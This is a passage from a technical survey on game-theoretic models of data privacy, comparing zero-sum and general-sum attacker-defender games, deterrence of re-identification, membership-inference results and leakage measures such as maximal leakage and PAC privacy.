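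The federated-learning game with one client and exact payoffs fits this pattern because model quality and protection cost then depend only on the client's move. The game no longer fits when each side plans for its own worst case, because the two leakage terms differ.

The equivalence also limits what a mediator can achieve. The mediator in the federated-learning paper is an oracle that can privately give the players correlated advice. Moulin and Vial (1978), in *Strategically zero-sum games*, study a class that includes games like $Z$ with costs added. They show that the games in this class are exactly those in which correlation can never improve on an equilibrium where both players use all their strategies.

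Zhang and colleagues give conditions under which the oracle always advises the server not to attack. A client that knows this would ignore any advice to protect itself, because protection would bring no benefit. The advice is therefore stable only if attacking an unprotected client is unprofitable, and in that case the server would not attack even without an oracle.

Strictly competitive games are equivalent to zero-sum games in a stricter sense. In these games, any change in the two players' mixed strategies either helps one player and hurts the other or leaves both payoffs unchanged. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games*, prove that one player's loss is then always a constant plus a positive multiple of the other's gain. Rescaling and shifting one player's payoffs makes the game zero-sum, so every zero-sum result still holds, including the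 result that a player loses nothing by committing first. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser (2024) trace the claim to a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa and prove a more general version.

An attack cost usually breaks the zero-sum assumption in a privacy game. When an attack costs more than it yields, both sides are better off if the attacker doesn't attack.

### Three defences and one attack cost

Suppose a defender must publicly choose one of three defences, and an attacker then decides whether to attack at a cost of 5. All figures are in the same units.

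| Defence | Usefulness lost | Leakage if attacked | Attacker's profit from attacking | Defender's total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 10 | 5 | 10 (attacked) |
| Second | 6 | 4 | −1 | 6 (not attacked) |
| Third | 8 | 0 | −5 | 8 (not attacked) |

A defender who ignores the attack cost assumes that the attacker always attacks. The total losses are then 10, 10 and 8, so the third defence looks best. Minimising leakage alone leads to the same choice. In the leader-follower game that includes the attack cost, the second defence is best. It would leak 4, which is less than the attack costs, so the attacker doesn't attack and the defender loses only 6 units of usefulness.

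A third approach uses the combined payoff $Z$, which counts the attacker's cost as a gain for the defender. The worst cases for the three defences are then 5, 6 and 8, so the defender chooses the first. But the attacker's cost of 5 does not reduce the defender's real loss, which is 10.

The derivation of $Z$ fails here because it assumes the defender's choice cannot affect $c(a)$. When the defender moves first, its choice of defence determines whether the attacker incurs the cost. Subtracting the cost then rewards the defender for provoking an attack.

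If the two sides move simultaneously, $Z$ does give the right strategies. The defender uses the first and third defences half the time each, and the attacker attacks 80 per cent of the time. An attack then leaks 5 on average, so the attacker gains nothing by attacking, and the defender loses 8 with either defence. That loss exceeds the $Z$ game's value of 4 by the attacker's average spending, which is also 4.

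Committing to probabilities helps the defender more than committing to a single defence if the attacker can't see which defence is drawn. Suppose the defender announces that it will use the first defence 49 per cent of the time and the third 51 per cent. An attacker who must commit to an attack before learning the draw expects leakage of 4.9, too little to justify attacking, so the defender's average loss is only 4.08. If the attacker can see the draw, it attacks whenever the first defence comes up, and the average loss rises to 8.98. A defender who can't hide the draw should therefore choose the second defence.

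### Deterring re-identification

The same reasoning applies to published records. Suppose a hospital removes names and coarsens details such as age and postcode until each record matches $k$ people. An attacker can pay £8 to investigate a record and picks the right person with probability $1/k$. A correct identification earns the attacker £100 and costs the hospital £100. Coarser records are also less useful, which costs the hospital 20 pence for each person in the matching group.

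A hospital that expects every record to be attacked minimises $0.2k+100/k$ by choosing groups of 22, for a loss of about £8.95 per record. If it instead takes into account the attacker's cost of £8, it needs only $100/k<8$, which groups of 13 satisfy. Nobody then attacks, the loss falls to £2.60 per record, and researchers get more detailed data.

A contract that penalises re-identification can replace some of the blurring. If the expected penalty is £12, an attempt costs the attacker £20 in total, so groups of six are enough to deter it and the loss falls to £1.20.

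This works only if the hospital estimates the attacker's cost correctly. If an investigation really costs £7, groups of 13 no longer deter anyone, because the average gain is £7.69. The hospital then loses £10.29 per record, which is more than it would have lost with groups of 22.

Relying on deterrence is riskier when the hospital has more at stake than the attacker. Suppose an identification costs the hospital £1,000 but still earns the attacker £100. Deterrence still needs groups of only 13, because it depends on the attacker's gain, but the greater harm raises the hospital's loss to £79.52 per record if deterrence fails. A hospital that expected every attack would choose groups of about 71 and lose £28.28 per record.

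### When the attacker's cost depends on the defence

The cost of an attack may depend on both players' moves, as in the Bayes-Nash generative defence, by a different team also cited as Zhang and colleagues. A data curator publishes summary statistics with added noise, and an attacker names the people they think are in the dataset. The attacker's payoff is the number of correct names minus $\gamma$ times the total number of names, so a correct name adds $1-\gamma$ and a false one subtracts $\gamma$. The curator's loss is the number of correct names plus $\kappa$ times the distortion of the statistics.

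Zhang and colleagues penalize the attacker for every person it names as a member, because otherwise it could name the whole population and catch every member. In a zero-sum game that counted only correct names, this would be the best attack against every mechanism, and the curator would have no reason to prefer one mechanism to another.

The expected charge depends on the curator's strategy as well as the attacker's. The charge depends only on how many people the attacker names, but the attacker's strategy is a rule for reading the published statistics, and the curator's noise affects how many names that rule produces. The derivation of $Z$ therefore no longer applies.

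The blackmailer in the coin-flip survey faces the same kind of cost. A true accusation earns 1 and a false one costs 2, which is the same trade-off as $\gamma=2/3$. Suppose the true answer is "yes" for half the population, respondents tell the truth with probability $t \ge 1/2$, and the blackmailer accuses everyone who reports "yes". False accusations then cost the blackmailer $1-t$ on average, and the defender controls this cost.

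At $t=3/4$, the blackmailer makes an average profit of 1/8 per respondent. A zero-sum model with that profit as its payoff would set the defender's loss at 1/8, but 3/8 of respondents face a true accusation. The difference of 1/4 is the blackmailer's loss on false accusations, which does not reduce the harm to the people exposed. If $t$ falls just below 2/3, the blackmailer stays silent and the harm drops from about 1/3 to zero.

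### From general-sum to zero-sum again

Because the curator rarely knows $\gamma$ or the attacker's prior, Zhang and colleagues score privacy by the attacker's cross-entropy instead. They train a noise-generating network against one that guesses membership, and call the result a "general-sum GAN".

With these payoffs, however, the game can still be equivalent to a zero-sum one. If $B$ is the attacker's cross-entropy, the attacker minimises $B$ and the curator minimises $\kappa$ times the distortion minus $B$. The distortion depends only on the curator's network, like the usefulness term in other adversarial training, so it doesn't affect the attacker's best responses. A cap on distortion doesn't affect them either.

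The paper's third option, minimising distortion under a cap on privacy loss, differs because the attacker's strategy affects which mechanisms the cap allows. Some mechanisms that meet the cap against a weak attacker would exceed it against a stronger one.

Zhang and colleagues also wrongly claim that cross-entropy makes the attacker's preferences irrelevant. One of their theorems states that if mechanism A leaves at least as much cross-entropy as mechanism B for every prior, then no attacker, whatever their value of $\gamma$, gains more from A than from B. The survey and a mechanism that reveals the true answer 40 per cent of the time and otherwise outputs nothing are a counterexample. The survey leaks fewer bits for every prior, with 0.189 against 0.4 at even odds and 0.070 against 0.188 when one person in ten has a true "yes". But at even odds an attacker's one guess is right 75 per cent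 of the time with the survey and only 70 per cent with the other mechanism. A curator who minimises leaked bits may therefore choose the worse mechanism against an attacker who wants one correct guess.

### Results on genomic data

The main experiments use genetic data from 800 people. The curator picks 400 of them at random and publishes how common a variant is at each of 5,000 positions in the genome. An attacker who has a person's genome tries to tell whether that person is among the 400. The measure of the attacker's success is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the attacker ranks a random member above a random non-member. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

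| Weight on accuracy ($\kappa$) | Trained attacker | Standard statistical test with a fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.73 |

The trained attacker does better than the fixed test at every setting, and both improve as the curator adds less noise. Training against a strong attacker produces a better defence. With $\kappa=1.5$, the trained attacker scores 0.72 against a curator who prepared for it and 0.91 against one who prepared only for the fixed test.

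The paper's tables also list a second standard test, whose threshold adapts to the published data, with an AUC between 0.16 and 0.17 at all three settings. If those figures describe whole curves, an attacker could reverse the test's answers and reach an AUC of at least 0.83, which would beat the trained attacker at every setting. But the areas may cover only part of each curve, because Zhang and colleagues describe the adaptive test as slightly stronger than the fixed one in another experiment where its AUC is similarly low.

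At equal loss of usefulness, the trained attacker scores 0.53 against the generative defence and 0.91 against the differentially private one. But the differentially private mechanism has an epsilon of 125,000, which provides no meaningful guarantee. Its noise averages 0.0001 per position, while one person can change a published frequency by 0.0025, or 25 times as much.

The two mechanisms also differed in where they added noise. Accuracy mattered at only 500 of the 5,000 positions, so the generative defence could add noise to the other 4,500 without penalty, while the differentially private mechanism added the same tiny noise everywhere. The result shows the benefit of putting noise where nobody needs accuracy, which a differentially private mechanism could also do.

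### The zero-sum value as a ceiling

Defenders of the zero-sum model can reply that planning for the worst case works whatever the attacker's motives. This is still true when attacks and defences have costs, because for any action $a$ that the attacker takes,

$$u(d)+L(d,a)\;\le\;u(d)+\max_{a'}L(d,a').$$

The right side is an upper bound on the defender's loss, and the zero-sum solution is the defence with the lowest bound. In the example with three defences, the bounds are 10, 10 and 8, so the defender can keep the loss to at most 8 by choosing the third, without estimating the attacker's cost. The defender's loss at the real equilibrium can't exceed this bound, because the defender could switch to the zero-sum strategy.

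This reply works only if the payoff is the defender's own loss. Neither the combined payoff $Z$ nor the blackmailer's profit meets this condition, because both subtract costs that only the attacker bears.

The zero-sum ceiling on the defender's loss can be far above the real loss when the attacker's aims differ from the defender's fears. Suppose an advertiser can ask a data broker for one fact about a person, either their hobbies or their health. The advertiser values the hobbies at 3 and the health information at 2. The person doesn't mind revealing their hobbies but would lose 10 if their health became known. Hiding the health information costs 4. Under the zero-sum assumption, the advertiser would ask about health, so the person's best choice is to hide it and lose 4. In fact the advertiser prefers to ask about hobbies, so the person loses nothing by hiding nothing.

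This difference in aims changes the equilibrium even when both sides move at once, because the advertiser prefers to ask about hobbies whatever the person does. But the person has to be sure the buyer is an advertiser, because they would lose 10 if an insurer asked about health.

A defender who has some idea of the attacker's costs can weigh a guaranteed limit on loss against the chance of deterring the attack. In the example with three defences, let $r$ be the probability that the attacker will attack the second defence anyway, perhaps because the attack costs less than it seemed to. The second defence then has an expected loss of $6+4r$, compared with a certain 8 for the third, so deterrence is the better choice only if $r$ is below one half.

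## What does a low equilibrium leakage fail to guarantee?

Even if the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, the value of the game is calculated for one prior, one release and one attacker goal, and it averages over outputs and people. A defender who relies on a low value can be wrong about any of these.

### An attacker who knows more than the prior assumes

In the medical example from Bell and colleagues, one patient in four is ill, and Eve loses 10 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. Alice disguises 30 per cent of ill patients as healthy, and Eve's average loss is 0.75 with or without the release.

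Now suppose that half the patients are young, with a 5 per cent rate of the condition, and half are older, with a 45 per cent rate. The overall rate is still one in four, but Eve can see each patient's age.

| Eve's average loss | Without the release | With the release |
|---|---|---|
| Eve does not know ages | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Eve knows ages: young patients | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Eve knows ages: older patients | 0.55 | 0.55 |
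| Eve knows ages: all patients | 0.525 | 0.35 |

The same release now cuts Eve's loss by a third. It had left her exactly indifferent between guesses after a "healthy" report, so for any patient whose risk is below one in four, that report now tips her towards the right guess.

A defender who knows what the attacker might see can plan for it. In the home-or-clinic game, an attacker who saw the time of each request cut the error from 0.2 to between 0.10 and 0.175. The phone can prevent this by reporting "home" for every morning request and "clinic" for every afternoon one. These reports are false 10 per cent of the time in the morning and 30 per cent in the afternoon, so the average quality loss is still 0.2. An attacker with a clock learns nothing new from them, so the attacker's error is also 0.2. Against an attacker without a clock, one mechanism designed for the average prior can do as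 well as adapting to the time of day, as long as the limits on service quality don't depend on the time.

Extra knowledge may help real attackers less than these examples suggest. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tested membership attacks on documents that a language model generates to replace private ones. Compared with an attacker who saw only the release, one with extra reference data had an AUC 0.009 higher on average, and one who could also run the generator had an AUC 0.004 lower. Extra information cannot make the best possible attack worse, because an attacker can always ignore it, so the drop suggests that these attacks used the extra access poorly.

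### Averages that hide the people most exposed

Suppose a secret is equally likely to be A, B or C, and compare two mechanisms. The first outputs 1 for A, either 1 or 2 with equal probability for B, and either 2 or 3 with equal probability for C. The second reports the true value two-thirds of the time and each false value one-sixth of the time. An attacker's best single guess is right two-thirds of the time against either mechanism, so a game scored on one guess assigns them the same leakage. But the first mechanism outputs 3 one-sixth of the time, and the attacker then knows that the secret is C.

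Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues (2022), in *Pointwise Maximal Leakage*, use this pair to argue for measuring each output separately. The pointwise maximal leakage of an output $y$ is

$$\ell(y)=\log\max_x\frac{P(x\mid y)}{\pi(x)},$$

the logarithm of the largest factor by which the output raises the probability of any secret. For the first mechanism the factors are 2, 1.5 and 3 for outputs 1, 2 and 3. For the second mechanism the factor is always 2. Weighted by how often each output occurs, the average is 2 in both cases.

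A defender can cap the factor for every output, which is the design problem in *Extremal Mechanisms for Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023). A looser rule lets the cap fail with a small probability, but adding noise to the output can increase that probability. The first mechanism stays within a factor of 2 except when it outputs a 3, which happens one time in six. If the defender then changes half of the 2s to 3s at random, a 3 occurs a third of the time and raises the probability of C from 1/3 to 3/4, a factor of 2.25, so the cap fails twice as often. Saeidian and colleagues therefore define another version of the rule that still holds after any later processing.

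The measure also depends on the prior. In the coin-flip survey, a "yes" report has a factor of 1.5 when the odds are even and 2.5 when the true answer is "yes" for only one person in ten. A defender who caps the factor for every output therefore needs an accurate prior for the cap to hold.

Averages over people can mislead in the same way. Sun and colleagues changed the membership game so that the target comes from a chosen group, such as atypical records or records with rare labels. They tested it on medical, financial and legal text, with three generators and several levels of epsilon. For a generator trained on clinical notes without differential privacy, the best attack had an AUC of 0.64 on atypical records and 0.77 on records with rare labels.

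Differential privacy lowered the average leakage at every level of epsilon tested, but a tenth of the records carried about 40 per cent of the leakage that remained, compared with 30 per cent for the same generator without it. These figures are weak evidence of concentration, because each setting had scores for only 19 to 36 records and random error makes such scores look concentrated. In the audit under differential privacy, 61 per cent of scores were above zero. If every record there were equally exposed and the scores differed only by normally distributed random error, the top tenth would still hold about 37 per cent of the positive total. The equivalent figure for the releases without differential privacy is about 26 per cent. Sun and colleagues call the finding suggestive. They also report that the most exposed records change from release to release and that no attribute of a record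 predicts its exposure well, as would happen if random error produced much of the pattern.

Their direct comparisons are stronger evidence. They mixed atypical and random records in one group and attacked both under the same conditions. On legal documents without differential privacy, with at most 5 per cent false positives, the attack identified 50 per cent of the atypical members and 12 per cent of the random ones. On social-media posts about drug side effects, with an epsilon of 4, it identified only 7 per cent of the atypical members and 3 per cent of the random ones. The attack's AUC was still 0.13 higher on the atypical records (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.24). They ran this comparison in only two settings, which they chose because earlier tests had shown a gap.

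### Releases that add up

If one release satisfies differential privacy at $\varepsilon_1$ and a second release about the same data satisfies it at $\varepsilon_2$, the pair satisfies it at $\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2$, because the factors that limit the change in odds multiply. In the survey, three answers to the same question, each with fresh coin flips, have a total epsilon of 3 ln 3, or about 3.3. An attacker who takes the majority answer is right 84 per cent of the time after three answers and 95 per cent after nine. Saeidian and colleagues cite a study of Apple's data collection in which each item had a small epsilon but one user's total could reach 16 a day, which allows the odds to change by a factor of almost nine million.

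Most of these games have a single round, although the 2017 paper by Alvim and colleagues cites earlier models of adaptive attackers who interact with a system. A strategy that limits leakage in one round can leak much more when the game is repeated. In the two-millionaires game, Alex guesses Don's fortune correctly 3/4 of the time. If they repeat the game with the same fortune, Don flips a new coin each time, and Alex always reports 0, then a single "false" proves that his fortune is 1. After $k$ rounds she succeeds with probability $1-2^{-(k+1)}$, which is 15/16 after three rounds.

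Don can prevent this by flipping the coin once and keeping the program. Alex can then learn at most that program's answers to her two possible reports, and her success rate stays at 3/4 however often she asks. Likewise, a survey respondent who repeats the first report leaks nothing more, though the researcher also learns nothing more from the repeats. But if the respondent draws a new report only when the true answer changes, a different report proves that it changed.

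An adaptive attacker is harder to handle because each query can depend on earlier answers. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) considers a service that answers queries with a model trained on a secret dataset. The curator draws that dataset at random from 128 candidates and adds noise to each answer to limit the mutual information between the answer and the choice of dataset. The noise needed is proportional to how much the true answer varies across the candidates.

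Suppose a query has the answer 1 for one candidate and 0 for the other 127. At the start, the answer's variance is only 0.0078, so a little noise is enough to limit the leakage. But if earlier answers have raised that candidate's probability to 1/2, the answer's variance is 0.25, and the noise needs 32 times as much variance as before. The curator in this design therefore tracks the attacker's posterior and uses it to set the noise for each answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that the total leakage is then at most the sum of the limits on the separate answers, whatever the attacker asks, but the curator has to train 128 models and run each query on all of them.

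### An attacker whose aim is unknown

A game needs a payoff, but the defender may not know what the attacker wants to learn, and measuring leakage in bits does not solve this problem. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) discusses an example by Geoffrey Smith that compares two programs run on a random 64-bit key. The first reveals the whole key if its last three bits are zero, and otherwise outputs 1. The second always reveals the first nine bits. A defender minimising mutual information would choose the first program, which leaks 8.17 bits, over the second, which leaks 9. But the first lets an attacker guess the entire key one time in eight, compared with one time in $2^{55}$ for the second.

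Issa and colleagues instead take the worst case over aims. Their attacker wants to guess some value $U$ that depends on the secret, possibly at random, and the defender doesn't know what $U$ is. Maximal leakage is the logarithm of the largest ratio, over every possible $U$, between the attacker's chance of guessing $U$ with the output and without it. Although there are infinitely many choices of $U$, the answer has a simple form:

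$$\mathcal{L}=\log\sum_y\max_x C(x,y),$$

where the maximum covers every secret with positive probability. For the key, the first program leaks about 61 bits by this measure and the second leaks 9.

The two largest entries in the survey's channel add up to 1.5, so the report can multiply an attacker's chance of a correct guess by at most 1.5. The prior affects this limit only by determining which secrets are possible. When one respondent in ten has a true "yes", the report doesn't help an attacker guess the yes/no answer. But if the question asks about one of ten equally common diagnoses, the report does help an attacker guess which of the ten a respondent has. A blind guess is right 10 per cent of the time, and the best guess using the report is right 15 per cent of the time, which is exactly the limit.

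The proof of the formula uses the same idea, splitting each common secret into many equally rare pieces until all the pieces are about as likely as the rarest secret. The limit still holds if the attacker has several guesses, accepts a near miss, picks the target after seeing the output, or values outcomes by any score that is never negative. It does not cover the blackmailer, who loses by making a false accusation.

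Maximal leakage, which takes the worst case over the attacker's aims, limits only the ratio by which the attacker's chance of success can rise, so it isn't a useful limit on an attacker who was already right 90 per cent of the time. It also averages over outputs, so it allows a rare output to reveal everything. For normally distributed secrets with normally distributed noise, it is infinite however much noise the defender adds. Minimising it therefore leads to different defences from the usual ones. When Issa and colleagues modelled the timing of keystrokes sent over a network, holding each packet for a random time leaked 2 natural units per packet on average, while releasing packets in batches at fixed intervals leaked 1.5 with the same average delay and almost never dropped a packet.

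Sometimes a defender doesn't need to know how the attacker measures success, because one mechanism is best for every measure. This happens when the only limit on the defender is that each output can stand for at most $k$ secrets. Suppose $k = 2$ and four secrets have probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The following mechanism leaves the attacker with two equally likely secrets after every output.

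| Output covers | How often it occurs |
|---|---|
| First and second secrets | 40% |
| First and third | 20% |
| Second and third | 20% |
| First and fourth | 20% |

For example, the fourth secret always produces the last output and the first secret does so a quarter of the time, so each contributes 10 percentage points to that output's probability. No allowed mechanism could leave more doubt, because an even split between two secrets maximises any measure of uncertainty that treats all secrets alike. The same mechanism is therefore best against an attacker who gets one guess, one scored in bits and one who wants to guess as few times as possible. If the defender always gave the first and fourth secrets one output and the second and third another, a single guess would be right 70 per cent of the time rather than 50.

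A universal optimum also exists when one secret is too likely for an even split. But the result requires that any group of up to $k$ secrets can share an output, and that the defender has no limit on average quality loss. Location services meet neither condition. For example, nearby places can share a report more easily than distant ones. The mechanism also depends on the prior, so it protects against an attacker whose aim is unknown, but not against one with knowledge the defender didn't expect.

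### Proved limits and measured attacks

The service studied by Zhu and colleagues provides PAC privacy, which limits the success of every inference attack on a secret drawn from a known distribution. If $s_0$ is the best success rate without the output and $s$ is the rate with it, then

$$s\ln\frac{s}{s_0}+(1-s)\ln\frac{1-s}{1-s_0}\le I,$$

where $I$ is the mutual information in natural units. The survey leaks 0.131 natural units, and with $s_0=1/2$ the inequality gives $s\le 0.75$, which is the attacker's true success rate.

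In larger systems, the limit can be far above what an attack achieves. Zhu and colleagues tested membership inference on CIFAR-10 after a million queries. Each record had a 50% chance of being in the training data, so blind guessing would be right half the time.

| Limit on leakage per answer (natural units) | Proved limit on attacker's success | Measured success |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{-12}$ | 100% | 100% |
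| $2^{-16}$ | 100% | 64.9% |
| $2^{-20}$ | 100% | 52.5% |
| $2^{-24}$ | 67.1% | 50.5% |
| $2^{-32}$ | 51.1% | 49.9% |

The attacker knew the 128 candidate datasets, the training method and the noise, and it used the answers in the statistically best way. But it chose its queries at random from the records whose membership it wanted to infer. Zhu and colleagues blame the gap on these queries, since finding the best sequence is computationally intractable. The low measured rates therefore don't show how loose the limits are. Trained attackers had the same problem. The measured rates are also averages over all records, while the proved limit applies to each one.

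Early measurements can make a defence look safer than it is. At a limit of $2^{-12}$ per answer, the attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time after 100,000 queries and 100 per cent after 600,000. The proved limit on the attack's success was already 100 per cent at 100,000 queries, which correctly indicated that the defence might fail completely.

Under differential privacy with a fixed epsilon, a service that answers many queries needs so much noise that its predictions become no better than chance. PAC privacy needs little noise when the candidate models agree. On CIFAR-10, a PAC-private service was right 87.8 per cent of the time at the strictest privacy limit, compared with 97.4 per cent for a model trained on all the data without noise. But PAC privacy's guarantee holds only if the curator draws the training set at random, which means leaving out half the data, and it is an average over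 that draw and over the outputs.

Differential privacy needs no prior and covers every output, but it can understate leakage about correlated records, as in the earlier counting query example. *Privacy Guarantee for Nash Equilibrium Computation of Aggregative Games* constructs datasets with correlated records in which even a lower bound on the pointwise maximal leakage about one player exceeds the upper limit set by differential privacy.
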